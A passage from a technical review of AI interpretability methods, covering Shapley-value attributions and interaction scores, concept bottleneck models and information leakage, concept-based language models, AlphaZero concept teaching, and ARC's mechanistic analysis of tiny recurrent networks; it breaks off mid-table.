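| Felt able to change the decision (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.46 | 4.84 |
| Knew which changes would help (out of 2) | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Knew whether an input had counted for or against them (out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.36 |

Shapley values worked best for showing whether an input counted for or against the applicant, which is the question they come closest to answering. They also made people more confident that they could change the decision, but did not significantly improve their ability to do so. The fourth group scored 1.05 on the questions about which changes would help. One correct answer was to ask for a larger loan, which is probably why people without an explanation did so badly.

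The scores can also differ between models that predict equally well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studied 24 datasets and proved that, if the true relationship contains an interaction, the scores from different types of model will keep differing however much data the models receive. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can order every pair of inputs while being both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. A bank that retrained its model could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason for refusal, with no change in the model's accuracy.

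### Scores for combinations

Shapley values are exact for additive models, such as the GAM that Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia records. If f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), the score of input j is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the value of fⱼ at the baseline, which is exactly how much the output would change if the input went back to its baseline. The score does not show the effect of other changes, since the one-input example above is additive too. Anyone with an additive model can see those effects by looking at the whole curve fⱼ instead.

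For other models, researchers can add scores for combinations of inputs. The interaction between two inputs is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For AND this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive number means that the inputs do more together than separately, and a negative one that they partly duplicate each other. The Shapley–Taylor index, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as a generalisation of Shapley values to sets of inputs, gives these scores:

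| | x1 | x2 | x1 and x2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each row adds up to 1, and a reader can reconstruct the model's output for all four combinations of inputs. But there is more than one way to divide up joint effects. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes an earlier index, from 1999, that dropped the requirement that the scores add up to the output. It would give AND's inputs 0.5 each and their interaction 1, for a total of 2.

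The main difficulty is the amount of computation. Calculating exact scores for n inputs requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of them. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) could do this for five components of a language-model agent because there were only 32 combinations. A passage of 100 words has about 10³⁰ combinations. Even counting only small groups, 100 words form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five.

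*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of why language models need scores for combinations of words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words count "never" and "fails" as positive, although each is negative without the other. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. It assumes that only a few combinations matter, hides words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, and uses the model's responses to identify those combinations.

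Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, got the question wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that those two words were harmful in combination with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. This hypothesis is more useful, and a researcher could test it by rewording the question.

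SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a 100-word input. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this roughly tenfold after noticing that when a large combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. They fit decision trees to the model's responses and extracted the interactions between words from the trees. The method predicted the model's output on randomly masked text about 15% to 25% better than single-word scores did. But it needed around 200 terms on two of the tasks, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to understand than single scores.

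In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to thousands of inputs and got lower errors than earlier methods across 54 datasets. The trees only approximate the model, so Thies and colleagues added a correction for the difference. The correction works well for single inputs but can make estimates worse for groups of three or more. They recommend it mainly for problems with fewer than 30 inputs.

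Scoring whole groups of inputs is another option. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that single-input scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that group scores can succeed. Using group scores requires finding the right groups.

Another approach is to skip scores and look for the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. For OR at (1, 1), either input is enough, while AND requires both. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, show that interactions can make this search much harder. In an additive neural network, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. If the network includes interactions, even among small groups of inputs, the worst case requires exponentially many checks. The search becomes manageable again if the interactions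 are few and overlap little.

### Removing one piece at a time

A researcher can test whether a language model's response depends on a particular word in the prompt by deleting the word and running the model again. Testing every word this way takes one run per word, which requires a lot of computation for long documents. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating all the results at once. The method partially suppresses many words by random amounts and calculates how the output responds. The number of runs depends on how much error the user accepts and does not grow with the length of the prompt. This guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms in the model's response, including those for interactions between words, shrink quickly. Tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, were consistent with that condition.

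Deleting one input at a time can miss inputs that matter, just as ablating one input of the OR network can. If two documents in a prompt contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, and both will then get a score near zero.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) runs a reasoning model with and without a chosen set of words, then divides the difference in output among those words in a single backward pass. This is fast, but any such division, like Shapley values, needs a rule for dividing up effects that words produce together.

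These methods are hard to apply to the mistakes language models make in practice. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected more than 900 failures by small models on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have steered the model towards a correct response, then scored how much each part of the prompt had favoured the wrong token. They could find a clear pair of tokens in only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. The lowest rate was on a benchmark for agents, where prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Even when the pair was clear, the scores were informative for only some failures.

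Researchers also struggle to measure which method is better. They often delete words according to their scores and see how much the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that, in some of these tests, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone. Interventions inside a model avoid this problem, but *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.24 between the SHAP scores of GPT-2's internal features and the size of the effect when researchers changed those features. The correlation may be low partly because the scores described one position in the text, while the interventions changed all positions.

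## Models made to reason through named concepts

A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Concept bottleneck models imitate this approach. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one network to turn an image x into scores for concepts that people had chosen in advance, c = g(x), and a second network to turn those scores alone into an answer, y = f(c). In principle, anyone can read the scores, edit one and see how the answer changes.

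A developer can turn almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty for wrong concept predictions. Labelling takes the most work, because somebody has to record the concepts as well as the answer for every training image.

### Birds and knee X-rays

The X-ray task used 36,369 records from a study of people at risk of osteoarthritis. The model had to predict the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had already graded. The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird labels contained many errors, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels. For example, if more than half the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave all crows that label.

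They trained the two networks in three ways. In the independent version, f learned from the true concept labels and never saw g's scores until the test. In the sequential version, g learned first and f then learned from its scores. In the joint version, both learned at once, minimising

(error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. For comparison, an ordinary network learned the same task with no penalty for the concepts.

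| Model | X-ray error, in grades (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The X-rays were a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two models' error rates were more than six points higher.

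The concepts also reduced errors caused by misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each bird species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint model misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the model had seen it against many backgrounds during training.

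### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues wanted experts to be able to correct the model's concepts. They tested this by replacing the model's concept scores with the dataset's labels, as if a radiologist or birdwatcher had supplied them. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. Correcting concepts also raised the accuracy of a similar bird model in *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (2023) from 80.04% to 89.41%. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and real birds of the same species vary.

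A concept can help predict an outcome without causing it, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may be a good sign of arthritis but not a cause of it.

When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. The second network had evidently come to depend on information in the scores other than the concepts they were supposed to represent.

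### How a score carries more than its label

Researchers call this problem leakage. Suppose that a model has to distinguish four equally common birds using a single concept, "brown wings", and that training produces these invented scores:

| Bird | Brown wings? | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Yes | 0.95 | 1 |
| Wren | Yes | 0.85 | 1 |
| Tern | No | 0.15 | 0 |
| Gull | No | 0.05 | 0 |

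The predicted wing colour is correct for all four birds, since both brown-winged birds score above 0.5 and the other two score below it. A model that used only the true wing colour could narrow the four birds down to two, so it would be right half the time. But the second network receives the exact scores, which are enough to tell all four birds apart.

Joint training rewards this arrangement. A common penalty for a yes-or-no concept is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct value. Lowering the wren's score from 0.95 to 0.85 raises this penalty from about 0.05 to 0.16. If the second network could not distinguish a wren from a sparrow, its penalty would be −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, and the lower score lets it avoid nearly all of that. The total penalty therefore falls even when λ is 1. When λ is 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the lower score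 adds only about 0.001 to the concept part of the total.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer that the exact scores add to the yes-or-no concepts:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is the exact score. In the example, knowing the wing colour leaves two equally likely birds, which is one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the exact score leaves no uncertainty. The leakage is therefore one bit, as much information as the wing colour provides.

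Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. Suppose a user sees that the wren's wings are brown and confirms this by raising the score from 0.85 to 1. The new score is closer to the sparrow's, so the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training X-ray models with only one concept each. Models given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models estimated the concept from the image, yet their errors were only 0.44 to 0.50. The best of them came close to a joint model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42. The single score must therefore have contained a lot of information besides its concept. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those of the models given the true values.

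Information can leak even if the first network learns only from the concept labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe a model that predicts whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "4" and "5", on data that contain no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts is always "no", which doesn't help with the task, but the first network's scores vary with the shape of the digit, and the second network can use that variation. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that turning images into scores preserves some of the images' structure, regardless of which concepts the scores are named after.

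Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for the bird concepts and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, even in independent models. Saliency maps are weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier, and Margeloiu and colleagues also doubt that the maps suit this purpose. But the result is plausible because every bird of a species had the same labels, so a network could predict the wing pattern correctly by recognising the species from its head.

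### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second network receives it. In the example above, the sparrow and the wren would then look identical, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Rounding also discards useful uncertainty, because a bird whose wings are out of sight gets a 0 or 1 instead of something like 0.5. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc fix. An ideal score would contain everything about its concept and nothing else, but the usual training penalty enforces only the first requirement. Even with rounding, a network with 112 yes-or-no concepts could convey extra information through its pattern of mistakes, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may persist in any form of score.

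Independent training removes the incentive to leak information, since the second network learns from the true concept labels. It also made corrections more effective in the experiments by Koh and colleagues. But without corrections, the independently trained model misidentified 24.0% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the jointly trained model.

Other designs add a channel of unnamed numbers z next to the concepts c, so that y = f(c, z). This recovers information that the concept list left out, but z may also contain information that is already in the concepts. If a user corrects the wing colour, the second network may still get the old colour from z, and the answer may not change. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of one number. This improves accuracy but, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, can increase leakage.

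Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) disputes the assumption behind all these repairs that leakage is bad. He argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled scales, for instance, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. In his tests on the bird data, missing concepts reduced performance most in models that limited leakage. He proposes allowing leakage but training the model so that its answers stay accurate after someone sets every concept to its true value. In the wren example, confirming the brown wings would then leave the answer unchanged.

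This would still let users correct a model, but they would not know what else had influenced its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. However, that model could at least account for its own calculation, even if the calculation were less accurate. A hospital that wants a second opinion it can correct might accept benign leakage, but a court that must give all the reasons for a decision should not.

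### Language models with a concept layer

Text has no short, agreed list of concepts like the ten for knee X-rays, and labelling by hand or with a large language model is expensive. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that labelling one dataset of 560,000 texts for 476 concepts would take about 267 million queries to a language model. For their system, CB-LLM, they asked ChatGPT to list typical concepts for each category of text, such as "Overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A smaller model then scored how similar each text was to each concept, which took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets.

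These scores were often wrong, so Sun and colleagues corrected them automatically. They set a concept's score to zero whenever it belonged to a different category from the text's correct answer. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the concept scores, with nothing passing around them. They compared it with an ordinary fine-tuned model, RoBERTa:

| Accuracy | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopaedia entries |
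|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, uncorrected labels | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM, corrected labels | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The corrected version matches RoBERTa, but the correction uses the answer to set the concept labels. A favourable review that complained about prices would get a zero for "Overpriced" because it was favourable. The concept then means something closer to "negative review that mentions prices", and some of the recovered accuracy may come from this change of meaning.

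Sun and colleagues asked online workers whether the texts that most activated each neuron matched its concept. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. This mostly measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a test of faithfulness. Removing a concept is a better test of faithfulness. When they switched off the "Overpriced" neuron, 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of them as describing something as overpriced. For the other 21%, the neuron may have been responding to some other sign of a bad review.

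Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts can determine every next word. To generate text, Sun and colleagues added a concept layer and a parallel layer of unnamed neurons to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The concepts were the category labels of each dataset, so the model trained on news had only four: world, sport, business and technology. Knowing that an article is about sport barely narrows down its next word, so the choice of words must depend mostly on the unnamed neurons. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore classifies CB-LLM as a hybrid.

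To stop the unnamed neurons from duplicating the concepts, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the concepts in those neurons, and trained the neurons to make it fail. When they then turned up one concept and set the others to zero, the model generated text in the intended category in 85% of cases for news and 76% for encyclopaedia entries. Without the extra training, the figures were 52% and 21%. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the unnamed neurons might still contain the concepts in a more complicated form.

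Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the text by its perplexity, which is higher when the original Llama 3 predicts the text worse. On restaurant reviews, CB-LLM scored 13.0 and an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 6.6. CB-LLM did slightly better on encyclopaedia entries, with 37.6 against 41.5. They consider differences of this size unimportant because ungrammatical text can reach about 500.

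In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a larger attempt, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Guide Labs reports performance within the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That is encouraging, but the models compared may differ in many ways. Training the same network with and without the concept layer would give a better estimate of how much the layer reduces performance.

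A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs seems to train the model's internal features to match labelled concepts, which could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its output. Suppressing a concept and measuring the effect on the text, as Sun and colleagues did with "Overpriced", would address this objection for that concept but would not rule out leakage, since a concept can affect the output and still carry other information.

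The model also learned concepts that nobody had given it. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reports finding thousands of them, including British spelling, the word "you" across six languages and broken Unicode characters. People could name these after seeing examples, but other things a network learns may be harder to name.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

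AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that human players might not have, then tried to teach those ideas to some of the world's best players.

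They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, so they compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones that it had also explored. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest entries that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ holds the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ those along an inferior one. Such a vector stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

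Many of these vectors were useless or already familiar to chess players. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then do better on new ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct them consistently better than activations from human games. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested the general method on concepts that already had names. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a known chess theme helped it solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these vectors affected its moves.

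Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

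| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving almost half. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept was statistically significant, but they present the study only as a proof of concept. If we count only the direction of change, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about one time in nine.

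The players may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard already look for such moves. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they controlled for this by comparing training on examples of a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The examples worked better, but the researchers made no such comparison with the grandmasters.

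In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero give up its queen several moves later and still come out ahead. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was clever. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

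Yet nobody could say exactly what the concept was. In another of its puzzles, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance near its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans improve the position of the pieces and exploit the opponent's weaknesses, but they admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. They add that any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, so a new concept may need a new word. The concept's vector was related to those for gaining space and recapturing pieces, but this gives only a partial idea of what the concept is.

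Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to predict behaviour, and by that standard the grandmasters made some progress. They became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen, but they still missed about half of them and could not state a rule that someone else might check or apply. In at least one case the training did not help. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept because that move favoured space over material.

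Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy, because a program can supply any number of positions with the best move for each. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that, according to the magazine, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with methods they could not fully explain to colleagues. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, though he thinks other tools might break them into manageable pieces. A concept bottleneck offers little help here, because its designers must name the concepts before training begins.

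## A 432-parameter network that resisted full explanation

Researchers can also leave training as it is and work out afterwards what calculation a network has learned, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Small networks are a natural place to start because a person can examine every weight. In one very successful early attempt, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2, because the count starts again after 12. Their network added whole numbers in the same way on a 113-hour clock.

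They found that the network treated numbers as angles. It represented a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, and added the angles for a and b using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for sines. The score for each possible answer c was close to a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each of a handful of values of w. Every one of these terms is largest when c is the correct answer. Removing those few frequencies ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm.

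Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task. These networks average the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that gives 4. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so this method gives weak scores when two numbers are nearly opposite each other. The networks compensate with several circles that place the numbers differently. Changes to the architecture determined which algorithm a network learned, and some networks used both. A correct explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

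### Finding the second-largest number

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, trained on tasks about as simple as modular addition. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. The largest of the networks that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next one they studied closely has 432, and they could not fully explain it.

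Both networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which process a list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step:

h₀ = 0

hₜ = ReLU(A hₜ₋₁ + b xₜ)

scores = C hₙ

Here xₜ is the t-th number in a list of n, and hₜ contains the activations of the hidden neurons after the network processes that number. The weights in b apply to the new number, those in A apply to the previous activations, and those in C turn the final activations into one score per position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer.

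ARC's researchers wrote out by hand a network with two hidden neurons that always gives the right answer for lists of two numbers, where the second-largest is simply the smaller. If p and q are the activations of the two neurons, each new number x changes them as follows:

new p = ReLU(x − p + q)

new q = ReLU(−x + p − q)

The final score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p. For the list (2, 1), the calculation goes like this:

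| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the 2 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(−2) = 0 |
| After the 1 | ReLU(1 − 2 + 0) = 0 | ReLU(−1 + 2 − 0) = 1 |

The scores are −1 and 1, so the network correctly picks the second position.

This works for every list. After the first step, p holds x₁ if x₁ is positive, and q holds its size if it is negative, so p − q always equals x₁. A single neuron could not do this, because ReLU would replace a negative number with zero. The second step subtracts x₁ from x₂, and the two scores are x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂. The first score is higher exactly when x₁ is smaller than x₂. This fully explains the hand-built network, but training does not produce such tidy weights.

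### Two tests of an explanation

ARC's researchers think confusion about the words "explanation" and "full understanding" has held the field back, so they replaced those terms with something they could measure. To explain why a network does well at its task, they try to calculate how well it does from its weights. They call the result a mechanistic estimate.

Researchers usually measure a network's accuracy by sampling, which means running it on many random lists and counting the correct answers. A mechanistic estimate cannot use sampling. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies inside the network, so even if two neurons were correlated on 100 random lists, a mechanistic estimate could not assume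 that they are correlated in general.

Bad mechanistic estimates are easy to produce. For example, if a network chooses between ten positions, we could guess that it is right 10% of the time without looking at its weights. ARC uses two tests to tell good estimates from bad ones.

One test compares a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy with an estimate from sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate. If a network is right with probability p, sampling N lists gives an estimate of p with a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so sampling 10,000 lists would usually give an estimate within a few tenths of a percentage point of the true value. This takes about 29 million multiplications, or a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Since a single estimate could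 be close by luck, ARC averages the error over many versions of the network, such as copies with noise added to the weights.

In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that a method of this kind always exists if it receives suitable advice about the network. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

The other test, surprise accounting, scores an explanation in bits of surprise. An event with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits, so a coin landing heads counts as one bit and a 1-in-2,048 coincidence counts as 11. An explanation's total includes the surprise of every fact it relies on, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy given those facts. ARC compares this total with the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Picking the best of 2,048 random networks would be 11 bits of optimisation.

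An explanation counts as full understanding if its total surprise is no higher than the amount of optimisation. If the total is higher, the explanation is probably treating several facts with a common cause as separate coincidences. Nobody can measure the amount of optimisation precisely, but it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

### Ten parameters and six regions

The smallest of the three trained networks in ARC's case study has 10 parameters and the same layout as the hand-built network. It gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. ARC's researchers rescaled its neurons, which does not change its answers, and found that its weights all had the same signs as the hand-built network's, though not the same sizes.

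Let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. It should be positive when x₁ is larger and negative when x₂ is larger. The researchers proved that

D = a₁x₁ − a₂x₂

where a₁ and a₂ are positive but depend on which neurons are active. If we plot every possible list as a point on a plane, with x₁ across and x₂ up, straight lines from the origin divide the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge, the same neurons are active and a₁ and a₂ stay the same, so D is linear.

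In four of the wedges, comparing the coefficients is enough to show that D has the correct sign. In one, for example, x₂ is positive and larger than x₁, and a₂ is larger than a₁. So a₂x₂ is larger than a₁x₁, and D is negative, as it should be.

The other two wedges lie along the line x₁ = x₂, where both neurons are active at the end. Here the network is always right only if a₁ and a₂ are equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the line on which the network changes its answer is tilted very slightly from where it should be. The network is wrong only on lists that fall in the thin slivers between that line and the correct one. The numbers in the test lists are drawn from the standard bell curve, so every direction on the plane is equally likely. The error rate is therefore the slivers' share of a full circle, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, which is very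 close to the measured rate.

This estimate took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to be as accurate. It also did well on surprise accounting:

| What the researchers checked | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
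| The near-equality of the coefficients in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The Alignment Research Center thinks it plausible that training used about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges nearly equal. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but more than half of the 40 bits come from the fact that matters most for the network's accuracy.

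### Why checking every region stops working

The explanation of the 10-parameter network was close to brute force, since it went through the wedges one at a time. Larger networks have far too many regions for this. Each ReLU neuron is active or inactive at each step, and a network is linear only while that pattern stays the same. Two neurons over two steps allow 16 patterns, of which six can occur. Sixteen neurons over ten steps, as in the 432-parameter network, allow 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these cannot occur, but the number of regions can still be enormous.

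A simple example shows why depth matters so much. Take a layer that computes

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. If we feed the result into an identical layer, the output rises and falls twice and has four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers give 1,024 and fifty give about 10¹⁵, although each layer adds only two neurons. A recurrent network gets deeper with every number in its input list.

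Brute force then fails both of ARC's tests, because checking all the regions takes much longer than sampling and every check adds to the surprise. If each of the 432 parameters takes 32 bits, the network fits into 13,824 bits. An explanation that needed a million one-bit checks would be far longer than the network itself.

ARC's researchers used symmetries to get around this problem for the 32-parameter network, which has four hidden neurons, takes lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. A symmetry lets one check cover several cases. In the hand-built network, for example, changing the sign of both numbers in the list swaps the two neurons' activations and changes the sign of the scores, so checking half of the plane also covers the other half.

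The trained network's symmetries are only approximate, so relying on them saves computation but introduces error. The researchers made two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. They roughly matched sampling and think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure of this than for the smallest network. They also used what they learned to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

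### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 432-parameter network, with 16 hidden neurons and lists of ten numbers, ARC's researchers looked for individual neurons whose job they could work out. Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to form a small circuit, with almost no input from the other neurons. If we round their weights to the nearest whole number, each new number x changes them as follows:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

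new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum of everything before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. (Both treat the maximum as zero if every number so far is negative.) Neurons 6 and 7 depend almost entirely on these two and on the new number, and neuron 1 depends on all four:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

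new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same gap, except that it leaves out the second most recent number when working out the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent. For a list that begins 3, 5, 4, the rounded weights give:

| After | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
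| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
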